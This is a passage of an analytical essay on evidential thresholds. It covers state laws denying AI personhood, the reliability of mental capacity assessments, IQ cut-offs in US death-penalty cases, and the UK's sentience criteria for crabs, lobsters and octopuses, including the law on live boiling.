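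She risks wrongly attributing experience to animals such as sponges, which have no neurons. That mistake would do little harm in a laboratory, where researchers use the presumption only to decide which questions to ask. She replies that science could later exclude some species, but if nothing counts against consciousness now, researchers can't rebut the presumption until they have the theory it is supposed to help them find.

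Sebo (2026) says in *Everything and nothing is conscious* that different presumptions suit different purposes. A biologist might presume that all animals are conscious because this leads to better experiments, while doubting that the evidence yet supports it. Andrews's argument is about how to do science, so it doesn't by itself give a reason to protect sponges to a legislature, which has to weigh the two errors.

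### Statutes that exclude AI

Several American states have denied legal personhood to AI systems as a category. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an online essay, counts twelve states where such bills have been introduced since 2022, of which these four have passed them. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

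Some of these measures deal only with legal status. Tennessee's law says that "person", "life" and "natural person" in the state's code generally don't include software or machines (summarized in LegiList's *SB 837*). Others also take a position on whether AI systems are sentient or conscious. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It had not left a House committee by August 2026. A Missouri bill would forbid the state to regard any AI system as conscious or self-aware (summarized in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*).

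Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that the bill's sponsor wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents such as car crashes. A legislature can do this without deciding whether machines feel anything. Corporations are legal persons although nobody thinks they have feelings. The Ohio bill holds users liable in a separate provision, and declaring AI systems nonsentient adds nothing to that protection.

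Under these laws, courts don't have to hear evidence about a chatbot's inner life, but a sentient system, if one is ever built, would be treated as property. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently. A later legislature could repeal them, but someone would have to persuade it to, and an AI system that can't be a legal person can't bring a case itself. Article 12 also rules out testing, but disabled people who keep their legal capacity can still ask for help or go to court. A state that wanted to bar AI personhood to keep liability clear could leave sentience out of the statute and set a date for reviewing the ban.

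## Do assessors agree? Tests of mental capacity and intellectual disability

England and Wales, like most legal systems, still test adults whose ability to make decisions is in doubt, although the UN Committee has argued for abolishing such tests. If two doctors would reach opposite conclusions about the same patient, her right to refuse an operation depends on which of them assesses her.

### The Mental Capacity Act, step by step

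*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old American woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor of 15 years has noticed her becoming more confused over the past year, and thinks she now seems depressed.

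In an English hospital, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* would require her doctors to start by assuming that she has capacity. Anyone who claimed otherwise would have to prove it, so if the evidence were evenly balanced, she would keep the right to decide. Her age or a diagnosis of dementia would not be enough to show that she lacks capacity.

The doctors must also take all practicable steps to help her decide before they conclude that she can't. They might treat a fever, reduce her sedatives, explain the operation in simpler words, or ask a relative she trusts to sit with her. They can't treat her as incapable merely because they think her refusal is unwise.

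If they still doubt her capacity, they assess the four abilities in the functional test. She must understand what is likely to happen with and without the operation, retain this at least briefly, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision by any means. Lacking any one of these abilities is enough to fail the test. Suppose the woman can explain what gangrene is but insists that her own foot is healing, although it is visibly getting worse. American courts often treat this as a failure of a separate ability, *appreciation*. An English assessor would probably conclude that she can't use or weigh the information. If she says instead that she expects to die and prefers that to losing her leg, she may well pass, even if every doctor disagrees with her.

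If an assessor finds that the woman can't decide, the assessor must then check that the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. Dementia could meet this requirement, but fear of a domineering son would not. Martin and colleagues wanted Parliament to delete the requirement. The UK Supreme Court held in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) that courts should ask first whether the person can decide and then whether an impairment is the cause.

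A court decides both questions on the balance of probabilities, so it finds that the woman lacks capacity if that is more likely than not. Under the cost formula, this is the right standard when wrongly overriding a capable patient is as bad as wrongly leaving an incapable one to decide. If she lacks capacity, someone else decides in her best interests, after considering whether a less restrictive option would work as well. The finding covers only this decision at this time, so she might still be able to decide where to live.

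In *JB*, the dispute was about what the person had to understand. JB, an autistic man, wanted a sexual relationship. He understood the mechanics of sex, pregnancy, contraception and disease, and knew that he could refuse. But he told a psychologist that a woman who had said yes could not then change her mind, and he held this view throughout her assessment sessions.

The first judge held that JB did not need to understand the other person's consent to have capacity. The Court of Appeal held that he did, because the decision was whether to engage in sex and not only whether to consent to it, and the Supreme Court agreed. The courts reached different results without disagreeing about what JB understood. Assessors can likewise disagree because they expect the person to understand different things, but they can also form different views of the person's abilities.

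### How often physicians agree

In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson, 1997), five physicians experienced in assessing dementia patients watched videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, without knowing anyone's diagnosis. Their judgments about capacity to consent agreed 98 percent of the time for the healthy group, but only 56 percent of the time for the patients. Seven of the ten pairs of physicians disagreed significantly about the patients.

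Two doctors who tossed coins would also agree half the time. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If chance would produce 50 percent agreement, an observed 56 percent gives a kappa of 0.12. Marson's kappa for the patients was 0.14, not significantly different from zero.

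In a second study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson, 2000), five physicians judged each person under several specific legal standards before giving a personal opinion. Their personal opinions about the people with Alzheimer's agreed 76 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Appelbaum, who gives the kappa as 0.46, credits the legal standards with the improvement. The standards may well have helped, but 11 of the 21 patients had moderate Alzheimer's, and it is easier to agree about someone who plainly can't decide. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the standards.

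The physicians agreed most often on whether these patients had stated a choice (84 percent) and least often on whether the patients appreciated its consequences (67 percent). The higher figure may be little better than chance, because two doctors who each pass 90 percent of patients will agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). On understanding, the physicians agreed clearly more often than chance would explain (kappa = 0.57).

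Specialists also disagree in larger samples. Five experienced psychiatrists judged mental capacity in 555 videotaped interviews in which people with Alzheimer's considered joining a medical trial or appointing someone to make research decisions for them. Agreement between pairs of psychiatrists, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.64. Some psychiatrists were stricter than others, and individuals were only moderately consistent when they judged the same interview again.

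Appelbaum recommends assessing a patient at least twice, at different times, before finding that she lacks capacity, because her condition may fluctuate. Using a second assessor can also reduce the effect of one strict assessor. Suppose each assessor wrongly fails 20 percent of capable patients and correctly fails 80 percent of incapable ones, and both must fail a patient before anyone overrides her. If their errors are independent, only 4 percent of capable patients lose the right to decide, but the two assessors miss 36 percent of incapable patients, compared with 20 percent for one assessor. If the assessors tend to make the same mistakes, adding the second protects capable patients less than this calculation suggests.

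### Scored tests and where to draw the line

Scored interviews leave less to a doctor's general impression. In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, Grisso and Appelbaum used them to compare recently admitted hospital patients who had schizophrenia, depression or angina with healthy people from the community, matched by age, gender, race and social background. Research assistants in three cities explained treatments to the participants and scored how well the participants understood and reasoned about them. To measure appreciation, they also scored whether the patients acknowledged their illness and the possible value of treatment.

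Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5 percent of any healthy group would count as impaired. The table gives the percentage of each group that counted as impaired.

| | Schizophrenia (75 people) | Depression (92) | Angina (82) | Healthy (249) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 24.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
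| Appreciation | 22.6 | 11.9 | 2.4 | not tested |
| At least one | 52 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

About three-quarters of the people with schizophrenia passed any given test, so a diagnosis is a poor reason to take the decision away from them. Doctors kept some of the sickest patients out of the study, and those patients might have done worse. Different tests also picked out different people. A court that asked only about understanding would find 28 percent of the schizophrenia group impaired, while one that required all three abilities would find about half impaired. Two assessors who follow different legal standards will therefore disagree about many patients even if they score every answer the same.

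Assessors may also score differently. At two sites, depressed patients reported fairly similar levels of depression on a questionnaire, but researchers' ratings of their psychiatric symptoms averaged about 28 at one site and 43 at the other. Grisso and Appelbaum attributed the gap to consistently low ratings at the first site, and noted that the rating scale defined its scores less clearly than the questionnaire did. They also found lower than expected reliability among some of the assistants scoring parts of the reasoning test, so a master scorer rescored all of those tests.

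Even when everyone agrees on the scores, the choice of cut-off affects who falls short. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* reports a study of 37 people with Alzheimer's who were considering taking part in research. With cut-offs based on normal scores, 31 of the 37 fell short on at least one ability. With cut-offs based on experts' judgments, 23 did, so the classification of at least eight people depended on which cut-offs the researchers used.

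The best-known scored interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, takes about 20 minutes. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, report that only 4 percent of psychiatrists use such tools. They asked 21 experts what patients considering new antibody drugs for Alzheimer's should understand, and the experts reached consensus on 88 percent of the risks and 90 percent of the benefits. This agreed list should reduce the kind of disagreement that arose in *JB*, at least for these drugs.

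Many patients are never assessed, because clinicians usually question a patient's capacity only when she refuses treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum cite research in which about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment, but their own results suggest that between 23 and 52 percent of inpatients with schizophrenia may be substantially impaired. In a study of 302 medical inpatients that Appelbaum cites, as many as 48 percent lacked capacity, and their clinical teams had noticed only about a quarter of these. A confused patient who accepts treatment may therefore be a false negative because nobody tested her.

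### Should the bar rise with the stakes?

Assessors also have to decide whether to require more of a patient when a mistake could kill her. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that they should. A finding of competence lets the patient's choice stand, so in their view the standard should balance respect for her choices against the harm she might suffer. A patient can therefore be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. The woman with gangrene might need only a rough understanding of the amputation to agree to it, but would need to understand it much better to refuse.

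Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected to this consequence in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990). They argued that someone who can decide whether to have an operation should be able to accept or refuse it. They preferred to treat competence as an ability and ask separately whether a refusal is so irrational, and its results so bad, that doctors may override it. Mark Wicclair also rejected a standard that rises with risk in *Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk* (1991). He argued that a dangerous decision may require more ability if it is also complicated, but that even simple decisions can be deadly.

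If competence is only an ability, the critics are right that a varying standard looks odd. A person's eyesight is the same whether they drive a car or a bus. But a licensing authority can still require better eyesight from bus drivers than from other motorists, because its standard is a rule about whom to let drive. A finding of capacity can similarly apply a rule about whom to let decide.

The loss formula shows when the threshold should change. Here the underlying fact is that the patient can't make the decision, and the action is to let someone else make it. F is the loss from overriding a capable patient, and M is the loss from leaving the decision to an incapable one. Suppose a patient refuses a flu vaccination, with F at 4 and M at 1. Doctors should override her only if they are at least 80 percent sure that she can't decide. If refusing would probably kill her, raising M to 16, the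 threshold would fall to 20 percent.

But F can rise as well. If the woman with gangrene is capable and doctors amputate anyway, she loses her leg and is denied the death she chose. If F were also 16, the bar would be 50 percent. A dangerous choice therefore justifies more intervention only if the harm of wrongly letting her decide grows faster than the harm of wrongly overriding her. Under the formula, the bar can also differ between accepting and refusing treatment. If she agrees to the operation, someone deciding in her best interests would probably agree too, so letting her consent stand does little harm even if she is incapable.

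The formula changes how sure an assessor must be that a patient can't decide, whereas Buchanan and Brock would change how much ability she needs. English law requires the same degree of certainty for every decision, so it can adjust only the ability required. The Act's Code of Practice says that understanding is "even more important" when a decision could have serious or grave consequences, and the Supreme Court relied on this in *JB*. But the Court also limited how much ability can be required, holding that nobody should have to foresee more consequences, or analyze them in more detail, than people with full capacity normally do.

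Appelbaum supports the "sliding scale" as a policy, and many experts think it reflects what courts already do. He would require a relatively high level of performance from the woman with gangrene. But assessors then have to agree about the stakes as well as her abilities. A researcher interviewed in Relias Media's *Tool measures capacity of Alzheimer's patients to give consent for research* said that ethics boards given the same study plan judge its risks very differently. A hospital that wants the standard to vary can reduce this disagreement by deciding in advance which treatments require the higher standard.

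### IQ 70 and the death penalty

A numerical score might seem to leave assessors less room to disagree. IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below average. About 2 percent of people score 70 or lower. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which reports results from the MacArthur samples, also defined impairment as a score two standard deviations below the mean.

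In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing intellectually disabled people, but left the definition largely to the states. The opinions in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) describe how the states and the Court have handled the definition since. In Alabama, a defendant must show that three things are more likely than not: an IQ of 70 or below, significant problems with everyday functioning, and the appearance of both before age 18.

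Florida once refused to consider other evidence of intellectual disability unless a defendant had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. Freddie Hall's seven valid scores were all between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected the rule because it ignored the *standard error of measurement*, which describes how far scores typically fall from a person's "true" score, the average they would get over many sittings. On a test with a standard error of 3, a score of 72 gives a range of 69 to 75 at one standard error and 66 to 78 at two. If the range includes 70, courts must let the defendant present other evidence.

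A Texas court tried to narrow the range in another way. Bobby Moore scored 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The court put his true score in the upper part of that range because he might have been depressed when he took the test and had a reason to do badly. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court held that courts can't use facts like these to narrow the range.

Neither ruling explained how to combine several scores. Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama for a 1997 murder, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. His school classified him in seventh grade as what it then called "educable mentally retarded", but he later tested at an eleventh-grade reading level. The state's expert concluded that he was not intellectually disabled, while two defense experts thought his scores were consistent with disability. A federal judge called it a close case, considered how Smith functioned in everyday life, and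 ruled that Alabama could not execute him.

The Supreme Court took the case to decide how courts should treat multiple scores. On May 21, 2026, it dismissed the case without answering that question, by a vote of 5 to 4, according to The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained*. The ruling in Smith's favor therefore stands. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* confirms that the question of multiple scores remains open.

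Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would let courts use any sound method, such as taking the median. Smith's median score is 74 and his mean is 74.6. If each of his five tests had a standard error of 3 and the errors were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 3/√5, or about 1.3. The 95 percent range would then be about 72 to 77, which excludes 70. But if the same error affected every test, the extra scores would add no information, and the range would be about 69 to 80. The Court had warned in *Hall* that repeating a flawed test can produce similar wrong scores.

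Another method Alito mentions is a composite, which ranks someone's combined performance against the population's. Few people do as badly as Smith did on five tests, so his composite is lower than his mean. If any two tests correlate at 0.8, it is

100 − (25 + 26 + 28 + 22 + 26) / √(5 + 20 × 0.8) ≈ 72.3.

Experts don't even agree on whether to adjust such scores up or down. Alito cites psychologists who trust the higher scores, because anxiety or lack of sleep can lower a score. Justice Sonia Sotomayor cites a professional association that thinks the true score may be lower than any of the measured ones. The association appeals to regression to the mean, but that would ordinarily pull an estimate up toward 100. The composite is a better reason to expect a lower figure.

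A single score can also lead to two conclusions, depending on the confidence level used. Smith scored 74 on the test the state's expert gave him. Sotomayor reports a 95 percent range of 70 to 79 for that score, which includes the cut-off, while Justice Clarence Thomas reports a 90 percent range of 71 to 78, which doesn't. Alito points out that the Court never specified in *Hall* which confidence level courts should use.

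The justices also disagree about what the cut-off is for. Alito thinks a defendant must prove an IQ of 70 or below, so a court may reject a claim once a sound method puts the IQ above 70, whatever the other evidence suggests. Sotomayor treats IQ as an indicator of intellectual disability. She quotes the statement in *Hall* that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number", and thinks scores near the line are a reason to look at how the person functions.

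Thomas, who would overrule *Atkins*, complained that the appeals court had asked whether Smith's IQ *could* be 70 or below instead of whether it probably was. This is partly a dispute about how probable disability must be before a court spares a defendant. Alabama's burden of proof sets the threshold at 50 percent, which makes sense if wrongly executing a disabled man is no worse than wrongly sparing one who is not disabled. If wrongly executing him were four times as bad, the threshold should be 20 percent. If all nearby values were equally likely beforehand, one score of 72 with a standard error of 3 gives about a 25 percent chance that the true score is 70 or below, which is enough under the 20 percent threshold but not under Alabama's.

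Even when the experts on both sides agree, courts might not act on their conclusions. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that Texas is now likely to execute him, although experts for both sides found him ineligible for execution. Lawyers for both sides also agreed that he should be able to present his evidence to a state appeals court, according to *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate* (Runnels, 2026).

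### What would settle the question

To measure how much legal standards and scored interviews improve agreement, researchers could randomly assign assessors to two groups and give the standards and interviews to only one. Both groups would assess the same patients, including many borderline cases, since physicians already agree about healthy people. Having assessors repeat some assessments would show whether they disagree because some are consistently stricter than others or because individual assessors change their minds.

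*Project DECIDE II*, a trial of support for people with dementia who are making advance care plans, includes a smaller comparison of assessors' judgments. Dementia care managers will assess whether participants can consent to making an advance directive, and a physician or psychotherapist will give a second judgment from a recording. In a separate online study, professionals will assess a written case. These comparisons should show whether different professions agree, but recordings can't show how much a patient's performance depends on who explains the decision to her.

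Researchers could test whether assessors adjust their standard for capacity to the stakes by showing them the same interview but varying the stated consequences of refusing treatment. Some assessors would hear that the patient risks a mild infection, and others that she will probably die. If the second group found her incapable more often, the stakes would be affecting their judgments, because her answers would be the same. Using several levels of risk would show whether assessors raise their standard at the same point.

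For IQ, the most useful evidence would come from people with scores near 70 who take several different tests over a number of years. Their results would show whether the errors in one person's scores are largely independent or tend to recur, and therefore how much more weight a court should give five scores than one.

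## Where should the bar sit? Sentience criteria in animal welfare law

Crabs can't answer questions, so a government deciding whether its welfare laws should cover them has to judge from their anatomy and behavior. In 2021 Britain tried to do this with a score. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had asked five researchers led by Jonathan Birch to assess two groups of invertebrates, decapods (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps) and *cephalopods* (a class of about 750 species that includes octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses). *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies to rate the two groups.

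### Eight criteria and five grades

Their criteria update a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. The older list required receptors for opioids, although an invertebrate might dampen pain with some other chemical. It also gave credit for any response that works like a human's, which a mere reflex could satisfy. The new criteria are:

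1. The animal has *nociceptors*, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli such as extreme heat.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those brain regions.
4. Painkillers, anesthetics, similar drugs or the animal's own neurotransmitters change its response to harm in the way they would if they eased pain.
5. It weighs a harm or threat against a possible reward.
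6. It protects injuries flexibly, for example by tending or guarding a wound.
7. It learns to associate harm with other events, or learns new ways to avoid harm. Merely getting used to a stimulus, or more sensitive to it, doesn't count.
8. When injured, it values painkillers or anesthetics, for example by learning to go where it can get them.

Laboratory rats meet all eight, and jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any.

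For each criterion, the reviewers stated how confident they were that a group of animals meets it. "Very high" confidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. "High" means that the evidence convinced them although some doubt remains, and "medium" that they had concerns about its reliability. "Low" means there is little evidence either way. Only high and very high ratings count toward the total, which gives the grade:

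- seven or eight criteria: very strong evidence of sentience;
- five or six: strong evidence;
- three or four: substantial evidence;
- two: some evidence;
- one or none: sentience unknown or unlikely.

Birch and colleagues advise lawmakers to regard animals that meet five or more criteria as sentient. For animals that meet three or four, they think protection may still be reasonable, for instance if the evidence is stronger for close relatives that have been studied more.

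| Group | Criteria met | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | 2 | Some |
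| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps, including king prawns | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 1 | Unknown |

The journal version, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), gives the same totals for true crabs, hermit crabs and clawed lobsters. The 2021 text is less consistent about caridean shrimps, describing the evidence for them as substantial although the ratings support only two criteria.

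This scheme is stricter than BAR, Birch's rule from 2017, which required only one credible indicator. His example was an experiment in which hermit crabs weighed electric shocks against the quality of their shells. In 2021 he and his colleagues had only medium confidence that hermit crabs make such trade-offs, so the experiment added nothing to the crabs' total.

### Why protect all decapods?

Only true crabs and octopuses reached five criteria, but the reviewers recommended protecting all decapods and cephalopods. Their main reason was that the totals largely reflect how much scientists have studied each group. Researchers choose animals that live nearby and are easy to keep in a laboratory, and they have barely studied penaeid shrimps or nautiluses. The reviewers never had high confidence that a group failed a criterion.

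Likelihood ratios show why a missing study shouldn't count against an animal. Suppose that 80 percent of sentient animals would pass a good test for wound-guarding, and so would 40 percent of animals that feel nothing. An animal that takes the test and fails has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one-third, so its probability of sentience should fall. An untested animal gets no credit whether or not it is sentient, so its lack of credit has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the probability. The scheme adds zero to the total in both cases. Since nearly all the zeros in the table come from thin research, a lobster's total of three means at least three.

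Birch and colleagues also thought that a law covering true crabs but not lobsters would confuse people and make protection depend on which species scientists had studied. Legislators have never treated vertebrates this way. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, but nobody proposes excluding less-studied mammals. Switzerland uses a narrower category, decapods that mainly walk, but the reviewers noted that this excludes caridean shrimps, for which there is as much evidence as for spiny lobsters.

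The extension is weakest for penaeid shrimps. They belong to a different suborder from all the other decapods in the table, so applying evidence from crabs to them means generalizing across the deepest division in the order. The reviewers included them specifically because a law covering only some shrimps would be confusing. That is a sensible practical reason, but it isn't evidence that penaeids feel pain.

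Skeptics complained that an animal can never fail such a test, and the reviewers tried to prevent this. They wrote that sentience is unlikely if good research shows that the indicators are absent, and that jellyfish might well have failed. But some criteria are much easier to pass than to fail. Elwood and Barr found in 2011 that morphine did not reduce shore crabs' responses to shock. True crabs, which include shore crabs, still received the top rating for criterion 4, because an animal can meet it with another drug or with its own neurotransmitters. To fail it convincingly, a crab would have to show no effect from any of these drugs or neurotransmitters.

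### What the law asked ministers to accept

The Animal Welfare Act 2006 protects vertebrates. Ministers can extend it to invertebrates only if they are "satisfied, on the basis of scientific evidence", that the animals can experience pain or suffering. Birch and colleagues recommended that Defra consider this condition met for cephalopods and decapods.

The condition is about what the animals can feel, but the reviewers recommended how the law should treat them. They wanted all decapods and cephalopods to "be regarded as sentient animals for the purposes of UK animal welfare law", which is acceptance in Cohen's sense. A minister can use the scores directly if he or she takes "satisfied" to mean "finds the evidence good enough to act on". If the minister takes it to mean "thinks it more likely than not", the test is a probability above 50 percent, which no total on the scale guarantees.

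Ministers have not used this power. Crustacean Compassion was still asking them to in *Join the #PodSquad*, its campaign page for the Act's twentieth anniversary in 2026. The government instead changed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill, which was already before Parliament. On 19 November 2021 Lord Benyon put down an amendment to add cephalopods and decapods to the bill's definition of "animal". The bill became law on 28 April 2022, according to its *Explanatory Notes* (2022).

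The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* lists the animals it covers and lets ministers add other invertebrates. Ministers need the approval of both Houses of Parliament to do so, according to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act*. Unlike the 2006 Act, it doesn't require anyone to be satisfied, on scientific evidence, that the animals can feel pain.

The 2022 Act also requires much less of people than the 2006 Act does. It set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which examines whether the government has given due consideration to the harm a policy might do to animals (UFAW, *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law*, 2022). Ministers must respond to the committee's reports. The Act places no duties on cooks, so it doesn't regulate how a restaurant kills a lobster. Other laws apply to cooks, hauliers and laboratories, but they differ in which invertebrates they cover.

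| Law in England | Decapods | Cephalopods | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | No | Yes | Controls experiments |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | No | No | Forbids causing unnecessary suffering |
| Transport order of 2006 | Yes | Yes | Forbids transport that causes injury or unnecessary suffering |
| Killing regulations of 2015 | Yes | Yes | Forbid avoidable pain, distress or suffering during killing |
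| Sentience Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Makes government policy subject to review |

PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* objects that decapods remain outside the law on experiments even though the 2022 Act recognizes them as sentient. The reviewers had recommended adding them, and thought ethical review would improve research more than obstruct it. Britain brought the common octopus under that law in 1993. The chairman of the official advisory committee wrote that the evidence was too weak to conclude with any certainty that cephalopods suffer, but that the octopus should have the benefit of the doubt.

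### Live boiling

The clearest practical consequence so far concerns the killing regulations, which already covered crabs and lobsters in 2021. They forbid avoidable pain, but few people had worked out what that meant for a lobster. Birch and colleagues compared killing methods in their review. A trained person can kill a crab by spiking it in two places or a lobster by splitting its whole body, and either method may take 10 to 15 seconds. In LSE's *Expert Voices* (2026), Birch says lobsters in boiling water thrash for around two minutes. The review recommended banning live boiling wherever a more humane method is available, unless the animal is first effectively stunned with electricity.

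Campaigners then argued that because quicker methods exist, the suffering caused by boiling is avoidable and therefore already illegal. A foundation made this argument to Defra and made clear that it would go to court if necessary, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). In Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025), published on 22 December 2025, the government promised guidance on which ways of killing decapods comply with the existing regulations, and said the guidance would make clear that live boiling is not acceptable. The government also promised to collect evidence on how live decapods and cephalopods move through the supply chain, according to Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare*.

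This was a promise to interpret the law, and The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* later stressed that it involved no legislative change. Local authorities and other inspectors have to enforce the regulations. The strategy applies only to England, so in July 2026 the Animal Law Foundation and others asked the Welsh government for similar guidance. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarizes their letter, in which they rely on the 2022 Act's recognition of decapods to argue that the Welsh killing regulations already forbid live boiling.

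That argument applies a conclusion from one law to another. The 2022 Act defines "animal" for its own purposes, which are to have a committee examine government policy. The killing regulations create a criminal offence, for which a prosecutor would normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the lobster suffered. Birch and colleagues wrote that nobody can establish invertebrate sentience beyond reasonable doubt, and a restaurant owner's lawyer could quote them. Guidance from Defra would not remove this difficulty. A regulation that banned live boiling by name would remove it, because the court would only have to decide whether the lobster was alive and unstunned when it went into the pot. The drink-drive limit similarly spares courts from deciding whether a driver was impaired.

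### Is five out of eight the right place?

The threshold of five criteria doesn't correspond to a particular probability of sentience. Suppose an animal starts with a 2 percent chance of being sentient, and each criterion is twice as common among sentient animals as among others. If the criteria are independent, meeting five of them multiplies the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raises the probability to about 40 percent. If they overlap so much that five provide no more information than two, the odds rise only fourfold and the probability is about 8 percent. Either probability would justify a measure that requires at least a 5 percent chance of sentience, but only the higher one would justify a ban that requires at least 33 percent.

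The criteria overlap. An animal can't have pathways connecting nociceptors to integrative brain regions unless it has both, so any animal that meets criterion 3 also meets criteria 1 and 2. That is enough for "substantial evidence" without any behavioral evidence. Squid and cuttlefish each met four criteria, including these three. True crabs met five without criterion 3, so their total depends more on evidence from drug responses and behavior. In a foreword to the review, the Cambridge psychologist Nicola Clayton also wondered whether criteria 4 and 8 tend to go together, since both concern painkillers.

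The criteria also aren't equally informative. Birch and colleagues consider criterion 8 particularly compelling on its own, and think an animal without sentience could easily meet criterion 1. They decided against numerical weights because these would be partly arbitrary, but counting every criterion once is also a choice of weights, and no less arbitrary. If each of the first three criteria counted as half a point, true crabs would fall from 5 to 4, squid from 4 to 2.5 and clawed lobsters from 3 to 2.

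Some supporters of the scheme would therefore openly assign a weight to each criterion. For example, valuing painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one, and weak evidence for either might earn a quarter of its points. Anyone who disagreed could change the weights and see whether the animal still qualified. If it qualified under every reasonable set of weights, the disagreement wouldn't affect the government's decision.

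They also propose subtracting credit when good experiments show that a trait is absent, so that a failed test counts differently from one nobody has run. A further refinement would take evolutionary relationships into account. Fleas would currently get almost no credit for nociceptors because nobody has looked for them in fleas, although no insect studied so far completely lacks the genes for the relevant ion channels. In the order that includes bees and wasps, most of the evidence comes from fairly large social species, but most of the species are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. Counting evidence from other insects toward fleas would reduce false negatives, and being more cautious about extending results from bumblebees to parasitic wasps would reduce false positives.

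The Scottish Government has published an alternative to counting criteria, in which scientists form hypotheses about what an animal may feel, compare them with all the available evidence and treat their conclusions as provisional. This avoids treating unequal evidence as equal, but it gives officials no agreed point at which to act. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* criticizes the eight criteria for concentrating on pain, and argues that legal protection should also reflect the other ways captivity can impoverish an animal's experience.

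### Birds in 1969 and insects now

Defenders of the threshold have compared it with the United States' decision in 1970 to extend its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals generally, including some birds. By 1969 researchers had found integrative brain regions in birds, some effects of painkillers, and learning to avoid harm, mostly in pigeons. They had not tested whether birds trade off harm against reward or guard their wounds. Birds would have met three criteria on the British scale. Defenders argue that if Congress was right to protect birds on that evidence, five criteria should be enough today.

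One could object that people in 1970 already had good reason to think birds were sentient, whatever the published research showed. Defenders reply that this was much less obvious then. Behaviorism was still influential, and many scientists thought consciousness required a neocortex, which birds lack.

The comparison is also weak because the 1970 law left out birds used in research and farming, which made it far cheaper than a law covering every chicken. It is a good precedent for setting a low bar when protection costs little, but a weaker guide to whether five criteria are enough to restrict a large industry. The decision may also look safer now than it did at the time, because we know how the research on birds turned out.

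Insects make the threshold harder to defend. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects. Adults in two orders (cockroaches and termites, and flies and mosquitoes) met six criteria, one more than true crabs. Pooling the evidence for all insects, as the comparison with birds does, would give seven. But the 2022 Act doesn't cover insects, and ministers have not added them.

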